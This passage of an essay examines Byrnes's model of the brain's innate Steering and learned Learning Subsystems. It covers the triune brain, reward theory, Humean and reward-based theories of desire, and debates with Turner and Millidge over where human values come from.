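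Whether an animal's preferences satisfy independence and continuity depends on how it trades one need against another. Suppose it wants as much food as possible, provided its average water doesn't fall below a minimum. Option A provides 1 unit of food and exactly the minimum water. Option B provides 5 units of food but leaves the animal 1 unit short of water. The animal prefers A, because B breaks the limit. Option C provides no food and 1 unit of water above the minimum. A coin flip between A and C provides an average of 0.5 units of food, with water above the minimum. A coin flip between B and C provides an average of 2.5 units of food and exactly the minimum water, so the animal prefers it. Mixing both options with C has reversed the animal's preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that a goal with this kind of limit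 may not be expressible as a single reward.

A strict order of priority would violate continuity. If no amount of food could make up for even a tiny risk of dying of thirst, no gamble between a feast and death would be exactly as good as a drink with no food. Richman's mice showed no such order between hunger and thirst. The share of times they chose water rose steadily as they became thirstier relative to their hunger. This suggests that mice trade the two needs against each other, as a single reward would require. But the experiment included no gambles, so it didn't directly test either condition.

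Hunger and thirst would therefore pass all five conditions if the brain followed Keramati and Gutkin's formula and kept track of the body's state. Other purposes do not pass so easily. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no reward based only on the agent's current situation can express certain tasks. In one example, which Bowling and colleagues discuss, the agent may do either of two things in one place as long as it does the opposite in another. A reward can express this task only if the agent's situation includes a record of what it did before.

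### Describing one function and containing one

Even if an animal's preferences met every condition, the theorem would show only that one reward function can describe them, not that the brain contains such a function. Similarly, a room might have a heater that responds to temperature and a humidifier that responds to moisture. An engineer could write one formula for the discomfort that the two machines together keep low, but neither machine contains the formula or computes its result.

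A system can also have a single objective function without behaving as if it did. Before training, AlphaZero played badly even though it already had its complete scoring rule. Bowling and colleagues make a related point about human irrationality, that how people pursue a goal is distinct from the goal itself. So neither the long runs and random switches of thirsty mice nor perfectly consistent choices could settle whether their brains have a combined reward.

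Dulberg's agent with four learners is an intermediate case. It never adds up its four rewards, but it does add up the learners' four estimates of future reward. If each learner correctly predicted the results of their joint choices, the total would equal the value of one summed reward, and the agent would in effect have a single objective. However, each learner estimates future reward as if it alone will choose every later move. The total is therefore not a correct estimate for any one reward, even though the agent uses it to choose each move.

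To test whether the Steering Subsystem contains a combined reward, researchers could give mice different mixtures of hunger and thirst and look for a signal that responds equally to food and water whenever the two bring equal relief. They would then have to change that signal artificially and see whether the mice learned differently about both. Byrnes's model predicts that valence would pass this test. Richman and colleagues found neurons across the brain that predicted choices between food and water, but their study didn't measure reward and recorded from only a small fraction of the brain. The pain experiments found drives that act on one another directly, which could happen with or without a combined reward. There is good evidence that the Steering Subsystem contains many drives and innate ways of settling some of their conflicts, but much less evidence that it contains one objective.

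## Why this is neither the triune brain nor reason against passion

Byrnes rejects both the triune brain model, in which a clever new brain struggles to control a primitive old one, and the much older, non-anatomical idea that reason struggles with the passions. His own model can sound like either because it puts innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem and nearly all knowledge in the cortex, and he admits that it resembles the triune brain.

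### MacLean's three brains

In lectures in Ontario in 1969, the neuroscientist Paul MacLean said that the human forebrain had grown very large but kept three formations inherited from reptiles, early mammals and recent mammals. The reptilian formation is mainly the basal ganglia, which include the striatum and pallidum, though many accounts of his theory add the brainstem. MacLean thought it produced instinctive behaviour such as defending territory. He assigned emotion to the early mammalian formation, the limbic system, which includes the hypothalamus, amygdala and hippocampus. He assigned language and planning to the most recent formation, the neocortex. He compared the three to connected computers, each with its own intelligence, memory and sense of time.

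In his 1998 autobiography, MacLean says that short reports of the lectures made it sound as if three separate brains directed people's behaviour. He therefore chose the word "triune", meaning three-in-one, for a brain whose parts could work somewhat independently but were not fully autonomous. He had been thinking along similar lines for twenty years, writing in 1949 that a "relatively crude and primitive system" still dominated emotional behaviour, and that this helped explain the difference between what people feel and what they know. So MacLean also put something like knowing and caring in different parts of the brain, and explained the difference by the age of the parts.

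The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the triune brain theory in his 1977 book *The Dragons of Eden*, and an article from McGill University holds him partly responsible for the common belief in a "lizard brain". Pogliano's *Lucky Triune Brain. Chronicles of Paul D. MacLean's Neuro-Catchword* describes a 1990 workshop at which John Durant, a professor of the public understanding of science, called the theory "more a metaphor than a theory", but also thought it was probably the most influential idea in postwar brain science, at least among the public.

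Psychologists kept teaching the theory long after specialists in brain evolution had abandoned it. Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, urge psychologists to stop. According to Salon's *No, you don’t have a “lizard brain”* (2020), the three checked 20 introductory psychology textbooks published between 2009 and 2017 and found that only two of the 14 that discussed brain evolution described it correctly.

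### Why the layers are wrong

The lamprey is a jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours about 520 million years ago. Cisek (2019), in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, reports that its basal ganglia have the same circuits as a mammal's in all the detail studied so far. It also has a pallium, the part of the forebrain from which the mammalian cortex developed. One area of the pallium contains a map of what the animal sees, maps of its body, and a motor region where electrical stimulation produces a wide range of actions. If evolution had added the layers in MacLean's order, a fish should have nothing that corresponds to the neocortex.

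Cisek thinks these areas have connections and chemistry too similar in lampreys and mammals to have evolved separately. He concludes that vertebrates had almost all the basic pieces of a mammal's brain half a billion years ago, in much the same arrangement. Some of the pieces then grew enormously in mammals. In a mammal's cortex, incoming fibres form columns, which evolution could repeat without much rewiring. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (Steffen, Hedges and Matheson, 2022) compares this to an elephant's trunk, which is a snout with different proportions, not a new organ added on top.

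The supposedly reptilian parts of the brain have changed too. *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* reports cell groups in the human brainstem that other species don't seem to have. Lizards and humans also descend from a common ancestor that was unlike a modern lizard, and both lineages have kept evolving since they split.

### What Byrnes keeps

Byrnes keeps the idea that an innate part of the brain guides a part that learns. He drops the third layer and the claim that one part is newer than the other, and his boundary cuts through two of MacLean's layers:

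| Structure | MacLean's layer | Byrnes's subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstem | Reptilian | Steering |
| Striatum | Reptilian | Learning |
| Hypothalamus | Limbic | Steering |
| Amygdala | Limbic | Mostly Learning |
| Hippocampus | Limbic | Learning |
| Neocortex | Neocortex | Learning |

Chen and Macosko likewise say that the dividing line is computational and has nothing to do with which part evolved first. Byrnes claims that flexible intelligence needs a large Learning Subsystem, and he supports this with the share of the brain taken up by the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum. The share is 87% in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. It doesn't depend simply on how closely a species is related to humans, since it is 77% in some parrots, which are much more closely related to crocodiles than to chimpanzees.

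"Old brain" is partly right as a name for the Steering Subsystem, however. In Cisek's account, the nervous system of the earliest chordates, the group that includes vertebrates, was mainly a simple hypothalamus attached to a hindbrain and spinal cord. The telencephalon then grew out of a segment of the hypothalamus. The steering side would therefore be older, though the "new" side would still be about half a billion years old. Byrnes suspects that the Learning Subsystem goes back much further, because the part of a fruit fly's brain that learns about smells may share an ancestor with our cortex. Such an early origin is hard to reconcile with Cisek's simple early chordate, unless our ancestors lost most of an earlier learning system and then rebuilt it.

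None of this affects how the two subsystems work now, since regions that grew from the same tissue can still do different jobs. The bigger problem with the resemblance to MacLean's theory is that it suggests the Steering Subsystem contains only base urges and the Learning Subsystem everything admirable. Chen and Macosko explicitly deny this, but they also call the Steering Subsystem the "ghost in the machine" that determines what the Learning Subsystem cares about. That phrase makes a collection of circuits sound like a person with wishes. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined it to mock the idea of a mind that operates the body from inside, and Arthur Koestler used it as the title of a book that drew on MacLean.

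Steffen and colleagues object more broadly to dividing up the brain. They say it has no purely emotional or purely cognitive circuits, because emotion and thought depend on the same interacting networks. Byrnes can mostly agree, since in his model even a simple fear usually involves a learned prediction and an innate response. Steffen and colleagues also suggest that each brain area contributes to many different tasks. That may be true of the cortex, but it is hard to apply to the hunger neurons, which have a fairly specific effect when researchers switch them on.

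### Reason and the horses

In the *Phaedrus*, Plato compares the soul to a charioteer with two winged horses, one obedient and one unruly. The charioteer is reason, and has to make the horses pull together. In the *Republic*, Plato argues that the soul has separate parts, using the example of people who are thirsty but refuse to drink. He says one thing can't pull toward a drink and away from it at the same time, so the soul must contain one part that wants the drink and a reasoning part that forbids it.

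Scientists later looked for these parts in the brain. In the nineteenth century the anatomist Paul Broca contrasted a "brutal" brain, which he located in the limbic lobe, with an "intellectual" brain in the rest of the cortex. Cesario and colleagues suggest that the idea of a triune brain has survived partly because it fits this tradition and the common experience of feeling overwhelmed by emotion.

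A recent version comes from Jeff Hawkins, an engineer turned brain researcher who influenced Byrnes's model. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins divides the brain into an old part, which produces urges, and a new part, the neocortex, which builds a model of the world. Byrnes thinks Hawkins also assumes that noble motives, such as wanting to understand the universe, belong to the cortex. Byrnes finds this contradictory, because Hawkins identifies "us" with the neocortex's model and says that this model has no goals or values of its own. If both claims were true, "we" could not hope for a better future or try to overcome our urges.

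### The hunger striker

Byrnes's main example is someone on a hunger strike for freedom, who might say that their desire to eat comes from innate drives, while their desire for freedom comes from reason or their best self. Byrnes thinks both desires ultimately come from innate drives. He compares the conflict to being hungry and sleepy at once, when a person may go to bed without eating or stay up to eat. Going to bed hungry doesn't show that sleepiness belongs to a higher part of the soul. Plato's argument therefore shows at most that a person has more than one source of motivation, not that one of them is reason.

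In Byrnes's model, each of the striker's desires also involves both subsystems, so resisting food is not a victory of the cortex over the brainstem. The smell of soup might lead to the thought of eating it, which depends on the learned concept of soup and is attractive because of the innate hunger drive. The striker might then imagine telling the other prisoners that the strike is over. If this thought has a strongly negative valence, because of innate social drives and what the striker has learned about the others, another thought replaces the plan to eat.

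But the conflict between hunger and freedom seems less even than the one between hunger and sleep. The striker can plan ahead for freedom, for instance by promising in public not to eat, but hunger doesn't seem to lead to any such planning. Byrnes's explanation is that making such a commitment requires people to think about themselves, which they strongly associate with how they look to others. Those thoughts trigger pride and other social feelings, so careful planning mostly serves the social drives.

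This may explain a public hunger strike, but appetite can benefit from planning too. Someone who wants cake can order it a week ahead, and a person with an addiction may plan carefully to get the next dose. Perhaps planning helps the striker's wish for freedom more because that wish concerns the distant future, not because it is social. Byrnes has revised this part of his account three times since October 2025, so he may revise it again.

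He also has to explain why the desire for freedom feels more like "me". He thinks "me" and "my urges" are learned concepts, like "debt", which people form to make sense of their own behaviour. People can't directly observe their own neuroanatomy, so we have no reason to expect the boundary between these concepts to match the boundary between the subsystems. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on the rest of his model. After years of thinking of smoking as part of who they are, a person might come to see their craving for cigarettes as an alien urge, without any change in which brain regions produce it.

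### A learner with no reward

Byrnes also argues that any explanation of why someone wants something must end with something that simply feels good or bad, and thinks this feeling must come from an innate drive. For example, one can ask why the striker cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of dollar bills. If the answer is that freedom leads to something else, one can then ask why the striker cares about that.

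The questions have to stop somewhere, but they might stop at a value that the striker learned as a child and now holds for its own sake, rather than at anything innate. Byrnes needs the further claim that innate signals originally trained that value. That claim is about the value's history, which we can't learn from the striker's reasons.

MuZero illustrates the historical claim. Byrnes points out that if its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and would never start fighting for justice. If every game scored zero, won or lost, training would push the predicted value of every position toward zero, and the planner would have no basis for ranking one line of play above another.

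MuZero is an imperfect comparison because without reward it would also learn almost nothing about chess, while a cortex without reward might still build a good world model by predicting the senses. But on Byrnes's view, that cortex would have no goals to use this knowledge for.

Some neuroscientists would disagree. Steffen and colleagues describe a family of theories called active inference, in which the brain chooses actions that reduce its prediction errors. Such a brain could act without a separate reward signal. The reader who asked Byrnes about curiosity had suggested something similar, and Byrnes replied that a brain can correct its model after an error without being motivated to avoid errors. People sometimes dislike being confused, but they also look for novelty and don't spend all day in a dark room, where they would make few prediction errors. Even if the brain had a drive to avoid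 errors, evolution would have had to build it in, so it would be another innate aim. That drive also wouldn't by itself explain why anyone cares about justice.

The argument from zero reward therefore makes a good case that a learner needs some built-in standard, but it doesn't show where in the brain that standard is. It also applies only to a learner that has never had a reward. As with the reversed scores in chess, a program whose reward became zero after training could keep using its learned values for some time, and an adult hunger striker has had decades of training.

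### Two gears

Byrnes suggests thinking of the two subsystems as two connected gears in one machine. People who accept the two subsystems often imagine them as two agents, each trying to get its way, but he says neither is an agent. The Steering Subsystem doesn't understand the world and has no explicit goals for the future, and the Learning Subsystem can't keep a thought going unless the Steering Subsystem responds to it favourably.

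He gives the example of a person who decides to have surgery on their own Steering Subsystem. The cortex produces the thought of the operation, and the Thought Assessors reduce it to a set of predictions. If the innate circuits respond to those predictions with a positive valence, the person may go ahead. The Steering Subsystem has no concept of surgery and no goal of staying as it is, so the Learning Subsystem is not overriding any plan of the Steering Subsystem's.

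Whether the Steering Subsystem is an agent depends partly on how "agent" is defined. It can make a mouse run from a looming shadow without help from the cortex. Cisek describes even the simplest nervous systems as feedback controllers, which act until they remove the condition that triggered them, such as a shortage of food. If that is enough for agency, the Steering Subsystem contains many small agents. Byrnes's point still holds for agents that foresee outcomes and plan for them, because planning requires the world model and choosing a plan requires valence.

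### Hume and Smith

Byrnes's view of motivation resembles David Hume's. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason can discover facts and connections between them, but that these discoveries don't motivate anyone who is indifferent to the results. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thought people believe otherwise because some passions, such as kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. This could partly explain why the wish for freedom feels different from hunger.

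Byrnes appeals to a different claim of Hume's, that statements about what is the case cannot establish what ought to be. He says that a cortex that only predicts its sensory input would contain only statements about what is the case. But Hume's is-ought claim is about what follows logically, and a person can correctly conclude that they ought to get up and still stay in bed. Hume's claim about what moves people is closer to what Byrnes needs.

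Hume's reason and passions do not correspond to the Learning and Steering Subsystems, respectively, because the Learning Subsystem also learns what to want and dread, and a passion for freedom requires a concept of freedom.

The philosopher Michael Smith made Hume's view more exact in his 1987 article "The Humean Theory of Motivation". He distinguishes beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so the belief that the prisoners are free tends to disappear when someone sees them in their cells. The desire that they be free tends to survive the same sight, and disposes the person to change the world to fit it. Smith argues that being motivated means having a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that the world is supposed to fit. He concludes that motivation always requires a desire, together with a belief about how to satisfy it.

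Smith's theory doesn't require desires to feel like anything, to be innate or to be in any particular part of the brain. If a wish for justice arose entirely within the cortex, with no help from innate drives, Smith would still call it a desire, but it would refute Byrnes's claim about the source of all motives. One could therefore accept Smith's argument and reject Byrnes's claim.

### Beliefs that motivate by themselves

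Other philosophers think that some beliefs can motivate people without an existing desire. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that people who act for their own future good, or for someone else's, do want to act, but that this desire may result from recognising a reason. For example, someone may come to want to buy medicine because they realise they will need it next week. John McDowell argued in 1978 that a kind person's understanding of a situation can be enough to move them to act. He thinks that someone who is unmoved doesn't see the situation in quite the same way.

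Smith replies that no state can be both a belief and a desire about the same thing, because a person who saw that the thing was false would tend both to give up the state and to keep it. But his argument leaves open whether a belief about one thing, such as that a promise is binding, could also be a desire to do another, such as keeping the promise. A Thought Assessor's prediction of valence is a little like such a state. Experience corrects the prediction when it is wrong, as with a belief, and the prediction also helps move the person toward the cake.

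The salt experiment is evidence for Hume's view. A craving changed the rats' response to the lever before they could learn anything new about it, so their knowledge of the lever didn't determine their motive by itself. Nagel and McDowell, however, are concerned with beliefs about a person's future or about what people owe each other. James Fallon seems to have such beliefs without the usual motives, but McDowell could say that Fallon doesn't see his family's needs as a loving husband would. A brain scan can't show whether that difference in seeing counts as a difference in belief.

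If researchers could silence the Steering Subsystem's valence signals without otherwise impairing a person, and the person still kept a promise because they believed it was binding, that would be strong evidence against Byrnes's account of motivation. Smith could say that the person's desire was in the cortex, and Nagel could say that the belief was enough to motivate them. If the person instead lost all interest in the promise, that would support Byrnes's account, but Nagel could say that such beliefs normally motivate people by producing those signals. Neuroscience can test where motives come from and what they depend on, but Smith and Nagel also disagree about what should count as a belief or a desire, which no brain experiment can settle.

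## Which part of caring does the split locate?

A father's six-year-old daughter has just started school, and he wants her to be safe there. Whether or not his wish is partly a belief, it depends on something in his brain, and Byrnes's model divides that brain into two subsystems. But asking where the wish is could mean asking about any of four things:

- The origin is the set of signals that trained him to care about her safety.
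- The storage is the set of connections that now hold what he learned, so that changing them would change what he cares about.
- The verdict is the signal that keeps or drops a thought at a given moment, such as the thought of phoning the school.
- The explicit goal is what he wants, as his brain represents it, i.e. that this child be safe at that school.

### One wish in four places

The explicit goal is the easiest part to locate. The Steering Subsystem has no concept of a school, so it can't represent a goal about one. It also has no concept of a road, a broken gate or next Tuesday, all of which the father needs to worry about the right things. His cortex represents these concepts. Many of the same neurons are active when he drives past the school on a Sunday or pays for his daughter's lunches, so they aren't specialized for goals. In Byrnes's model, the goal is an ordinary part of the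 world model that has acquired a strong valence.

Either the goal or the valence can occur without the other. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, distinguishes felt desires from goals and thinks many philosophers confuse the two. The father may plan to phone the school at noon and feel no urge to do so all morning. If he hears a siren, he may feel a strong urge before he has any plan.

Most of what the father has learned about his daughter's safety is stored in the Thought Assessors. Thoughts of her being hurt have often come before stress, and thoughts of her being safe before relief, so the connections from those thoughts to the Assessors have changed. But some of what he has learned is stored in the cortex. Byrnes suspects that when one concept is very active, related concepts become slightly active too, and that these also affect valence. A broken gate makes the father think of the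 road, and the road makes him think of cars. If he had never learned that cars injure people, the gate wouldn't worry him, even if the thought of his daughter being hurt upset him just as much.

The verdict is harder to place. The Steering Subsystem issues the actual valence, but it often just defers to an Assessor. When a reader asked Byrnes whether learned circuits then supply all the information that guides thought, he answered "basically yes", within the limits of a simplified model. The Steering Subsystem is then like a manager who signs whatever letters her assistant drafts. The letters need her signature to go out, but she doesn't write them. Similarly, if silencing the valence signal ended the father's concern for his daughter, that would show that his concern needs the signal, but not that the Steering Subsystem contains it.

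Byrnes can reply that the Steering Subsystem rarely just passes the predicted valence through unchanged. It also receives predictions of stress, crying and much else, and innate rules can use these to change the valence, as he thinks happened when salt-starved rats first saw the salt lever. Perhaps the thought of his daughter crying produces a stronger valence than past valence alone would predict. No one knows how much the innate rules add to a wish like this one.

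According to Byrnes, the wish gets its motivating force from the Steering Subsystem. He expects the human hypothalamus, like a rodent's, to contain cells that organise parenting. The father's brainstem could have reacted to the sound of his baby's crying without any concept of a daughter. The Assessors would then have learned to predict that reaction from her face, later from the thought of her falling, and eventually from the thought of an unlocked gate, without his ever having to see her get hurt at school. Other innate drives may have contributed, including a drive for approval, since he would probably like the other parents to think well of him.

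So if Byrnes is right, the father's caring originates in the Steering Subsystem but isn't wholly contained there. The explicit goal and nearly all of the storage are in the Learning Subsystem, and the verdict depends on both subsystems.

### When the origin is gone

Byrnes gives a personal example of a value that has outlasted its original purpose. He thinks his social drives and the situations he has been in led him to believe that acting with integrity is good. But he says his desire to do so is now "installed inside me, not just a means to an end". He feels some motivation to act with integrity even when he is sure nobody would catch him doing otherwise, though he adds that it isn't always enough.

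The formula for learning to like cake gives a rough idea of how long a stored value could last. Suppose that all the father's innate responses to his daughter stopped overnight, so that whenever the Steering Subsystem overrode a prediction about her, it issued a valence of 0. After n overrides, the learned value would be

Vₙ = (1 − α)ⁿ · V₀,

where V₀ is the value at the start and α is the learning rate. If V₀ is 1 and α is 0.1, the value falls to 0.48 after seven overrides and 0.12 after twenty. Thoughts on which the Steering Subsystem defers don't count, because they leave V unchanged. If only one thought in fifty brought an override, it would take about 350 thoughts to halve the value. These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores everything else that might keep the value alive, such as the father's belief that he ought to love his child. But they show how he could go on caring for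 weeks or months after the original source of the caring had disappeared.

Damage to the storage could have the opposite effect. Frontal damage like patient EVR's can remove much of a person's concern for others without removing their knowledge, even if the hypothalamus and brainstem are intact.

Byrnes's model can accommodate this in at least two ways. The damage may have cut the route by which thoughts about other people reach the Assessors. Or EVR may no longer have had those thoughts when he made choices, although he could still produce them when a tester asked. Asking such a patient to imagine his wife's disappointment should bring back his bodily reaction to it in the second case but not in the first. In both cases, he should still react normally to pain or a sudden noise. Without such tests, EVR's case only weakly supports the model, because a model in which thoughts, predictions and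 verdicts must all work together can explain the effects of almost any injury. But his case is a clear counterexample to the simpler view that caring is in the Steering Subsystem and knowing is in the cortex.

### Desire as reward

Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, describes three theories of what a desire essentially is: a state that leads to action, a state connected with pleasure, or a state that makes reward-based learning possible. He defended the third in his 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire* and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in 2014. On this theory, to desire something for its own sake is to have a brain that treats it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a particular kind of learning.

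The father desires his daughter's safety even when he is asleep, so the desire can't consist of a signal that is active only now and then. Schroeder identifies it with a lasting feature of how the brain is organised, which makes representing his daughter as safe contribute to a reward signal. The father wants the gate repaired only as a means to her safety, and he wants her to be safe at school today because that is an instance of it. Arpaly and Schroeder think such desires are just products of what a person desires for its own sake and what they believe. School would therefore enter the father's desire through his beliefs.

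Under this theory, a desire can depend on both of Byrnes's subsystems. According to a review of *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder puts representations of external things in the cortex, including the orbitofrontal cortex, and representations of the body's needs in the hypothalamus. Both kinds of representation count as desires because they can send signals to the dopamine cells of the midbrain. Byrnes assigns the cortex to one subsystem and the midbrain to the other, so the father's desire would depend on a connection between the two. Cortical damage like EVR's could remove the desire itself.

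The best argument for the theory is that it explains why action, pleasure and learning usually go together without making desire depend on any one action or feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is the action-based one, on which a desire is simply a disposition to act. But the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he sees, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He has the disposition, but it seems wrong to say he wants the radios to be on. Schroeder can agree, because nothing in the story makes a playing radio a reward for this man. It is less clear what Schroeder should conclude if the man's brain produced a reward signal each time he turned one on and nothing else about him changed.

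Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, accepts that desires belong to the reward system but thinks Schroeder has picked the wrong part of it. The reward system tracks how much reward the animal is receiving now and how much it expects to receive next. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the tracking of current reward. Pober objects that people act on a desire before they get what they want. The father phones the school before he learns that his daughter is safe, so the reward from the news comes too late to explain the call.

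Pober illustrates the timing with a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, in which monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left lever when a light blinked. In early trials, their dopamine neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. After the monkeys had learned the task, the burst came when the light blinked, and the juice no longer triggered one. Pober therefore takes a desire for juice to be the lasting tendency to respond to signs that juice is coming.

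His theory also fits how people ordinarily talk about desire. He imagines Marge, who is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries them out of politeness and loves them. It is natural to say that she acquired a new desire at dinner. But if desire depends on what turns out to be rewarding, she had wanted frog legs all along. Schroeder could say that she had always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do, which is possible but less natural.

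Arpaly and Schroeder had considered something like Pober's version and rejected it because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that a person can both believe and want that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. Both states have the same content, which can turn out true or false. They differ only in direction of fit, meaning whether the state should match the world or the world should match the state. This reply seems right, because a prediction of reward can also guide action toward what it predicts.

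In terms of the chess program, Pober moves desire from reward toward the value function. The match is only approximate, because Schroeder counts some learned things, such as a dance partner's smile, as rewards in their own right, whereas Byrnes traces all reward to innate circuits. The disagreement about desire affects how much we blame people for acting on an addiction. Addictive drugs make the brain predict more reward than they deliver. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that the resulting extra pull is not part of what the addicted person desires, so the person is less to blame for acting on it. Pober counts it as part of the desire, so this particular excuse fails. The same disagreement applies to a father who phones the school every hour, although good news hardly relieves him. Whether he cares as much as his calls suggest depends on whether caring is measured by what moves him or by what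 satisfies him.

Schroeder treats the desire for food as only a means, because it comes and goes with appetite, and thinks the underlying desire is for the balance that the hypothalamus maintains. In another objection, a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that the right level of blood sugar is surely not all that a hungry child reaching for a roll wants for its own sake.

A wish doesn't have to be about whatever trained it. Even if innate reactions to distress trained the father's wish, it would be the same mistake to conclude that he really wants to avoid distress. Suppose a doctor offered him a pill that would keep him calm whatever happened to his daughter. Most parents would refuse it. Byrnes's model can explain why, since the thought of taking the pill includes the thought of her being hurt while he does nothing, and that thought has a strongly negative valence when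 he is deciding.

Some philosophers avoid choosing one part of the brain. Tooming's *Desire's Own Reasons* treats desire as a cluster of components, without identifying it with whatever in the brain underlies them. This view fits the father's case, but it gives up Schroeder's hope that neuroscience will reveal what desire is.

### What genes can specify

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner applies Byrnes's wiring argument to some of the values that seem most innate. He argues that genes can't build a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person thinks about their family. He believes the same of circuits that detect thoughts about death, cheating on a partner, or another person's higher status. He compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, the engineer can't write code that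 finds the AI's concept of a tree, because nobody knows where or how the AI will represent it. Like Byrnes, Turner accepts that genes can connect innate reactions to the senses.

Turner considers three possibilities: evolution found a way to locate learned concepts and engineers could copy it, evolution found a way but engineers couldn't copy it, or evolution never located most of these concepts. He thinks the last is by far the most likely. He first gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After talking with another researcher, he gave an 8% chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events, which he later lowered to 3%.

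He also considers the possibility that a concept forms in much the same place in everyone, as face patches do. He answers that the brains of people blind from birth are organised very differently. A circuit that checked the place where sighted people represent other people would check the wrong place in a blind person, yet blind people care about others too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the face region, at least, is in the usual place in people blind from birth. It is more persuasive for a concept like "my daughter", which no experiment has shown to have a standard location.

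Readers suggested several ways around the problem. One pointed to chicks, which follow whatever large thing moves near them early in life, usually a parent, though it can be a human or a glider. The innate detector is crude, but it only has to pick out the right thing for long enough to train a better detector. A similar circuit could store the face a child sees most, or respond to people whose smell resembles that of amniotic fluid. Turner agrees that genes can do such things, but says this works through the senses, not by locating the concept of family in the world model. He also concedes that family is a relatively easy case, because children can usually see and hear their relatives nearby.

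Another reader proposed that genes could encode a few rough examples of a thing, which would then pick out the neurons that respond most strongly to all of them. Turner thinks this is possible in principle but would probably fail in practice. A third reader argued that animals had circuits for hunger and danger long before they had a cortex, and that the cortex then learned to predict the state of those circuits, so thinking of a dangerous person automatically activates the older fear circuits. This is close to Byrnes's account of the Thought Assessors. Turner expects some of this happens, but asked for evidence that it gives genes access to abstract concepts.

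Much of this dispute is about the word "directly". If genes give parents a strong reaction to an infant's cry, smell and touch, nearly every parent may come to love their child, even though no gene encodes the idea of a child. Turner's argument counts against an innate wish about school, and probably against an innate circuit for thoughts about family, but not against innate signals that make such wishes almost inevitable.

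The split also suggests that the innate part is much simpler than what grows from it. A commenter on *The heritability of human values*, an essay critical of this view, estimates that describing the innate reward circuits would take perhaps thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. These figures are guesses, but a large gap is plausible because the genome holds so little information. Most of the detail in what adults like and want therefore has to come from something other than the innate circuits.

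### Values learned from other people

Beren Millidge, who has studied both neuroscience and machine learning, thinks most of that detail comes from culture. In 2023 he proposed that human values are mainly concepts that people learn through language, and that the cortex stores them in a web of associations. He otherwise sees the brain much as Byrnes does, but thinks Byrnes pays too much attention to innate rewards. He would rather study the cortex and its connections to the reward system to explain the values that people most want to understand.

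Hunger, thirst and cold produce strong rewards and punishments, but someone who has food and shelter gets few such signals and still has to decide what to do all day. Millidge thinks people then rely on what they have learned about how someone in their position ought to act. The cortex can predict this much as it predicts anything else, and can plan accordingly. It also sends signals to the dopamine neurons, so a learned idea such as fairness can come to act as a reward and train the person further.

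He also has an explanation for how values spread between ideas. He thinks the brain represents concepts roughly as points in a space where related concepts are close together, and that a learned value function assigns a value to each point. In the simplest version, the value of a concept x is

V(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where the weights w are what the person has learned from reward. Suppose the father represents neglect as (1, 0) and has weights of (−1, 0), so the value of neglect is −1. He represents letting a child walk to school alone as (0, 1), which has a value of 0. Then he spends a year hearing his neighbours mention the two together, and his representation of walking alone moves to (0.6, 0.8). Its value is now −0.6. No child has come to harm and the weights haven't changed, but he has come to disapprove of something he used to think harmless. Millidge thinks propaganda works like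 this, and that it explains why people's views on logically unrelated political issues so often go together.

The variety of human values is the best argument for his position. People change their values after reading a book, joining a group or moving to another country, but their innate drives presumably stay much the same. One father might think a good parent walks a six-year-old to school, while another thinks a good parent teaches her to go by herself. Both may love their daughters and want their neighbours' respect. They differ in what they have learned, which nobody could discover by studying the hypothalamus.

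But a person can learn what they ought to do without wanting to do it. James Fallon knows what a good husband would do but needs his game to make him act on it, whereas Millidge's account might lead one to expect a comfortable man with that knowledge simply to act on it. Some further motive seems necessary, and Millidge mostly provides one. He says that parents and peers reward children for showing the right values, and that words like "good" acquire a positive valence.

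Byrnes pressed this point in his comment on the proposal. He said that someone who is neither hungry nor cold still wants to impress their friends, and he put that desire in the same category as eating when hungry. Millidge accepted that social status is rewarding in itself, but added that people pursue it by living up to the values around them, so the same drive leads to very different behaviour in different places. He doubted that they disagreed much. They do seem to largely agree about the origin of values, and their main disagreement is about how much that origin explains.

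They also differed over language. Byrnes pointed out that people can easily value one meaning of a word and not another, that some struggle to put their values into words, and that inner speech matters more to some than to others. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts in the cortex, which mostly line up with words. That answers the objection, but it makes his notion of values very similar to Byrnes's explicit goals.

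The values people state can also be a poor guide to what motivates them. Byrnes borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander in which a person finds it rewarding to think about studying Swahili but not to study it, so they keep intending to study and never do. Another reader warned that the values people put into words may be the ones that spread most easily. If so, we would learn more from language about what people admire than about what they do.

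Part of Millidge's proposal, if true, would contradict Byrnes's model, in which a thought can't persist for long without positive valence. Millidge thinks learned ideas about what one should do can sometimes guide behaviour without going through the reward system, and that people also repeat what they did last time out of habit, even if it was never rewarded. Researchers could test this if they could somehow silence the father's valence signals. If he still walked to the school gate each morning, some of what looks like caring would not depend on those signals from the Steering Subsystem.

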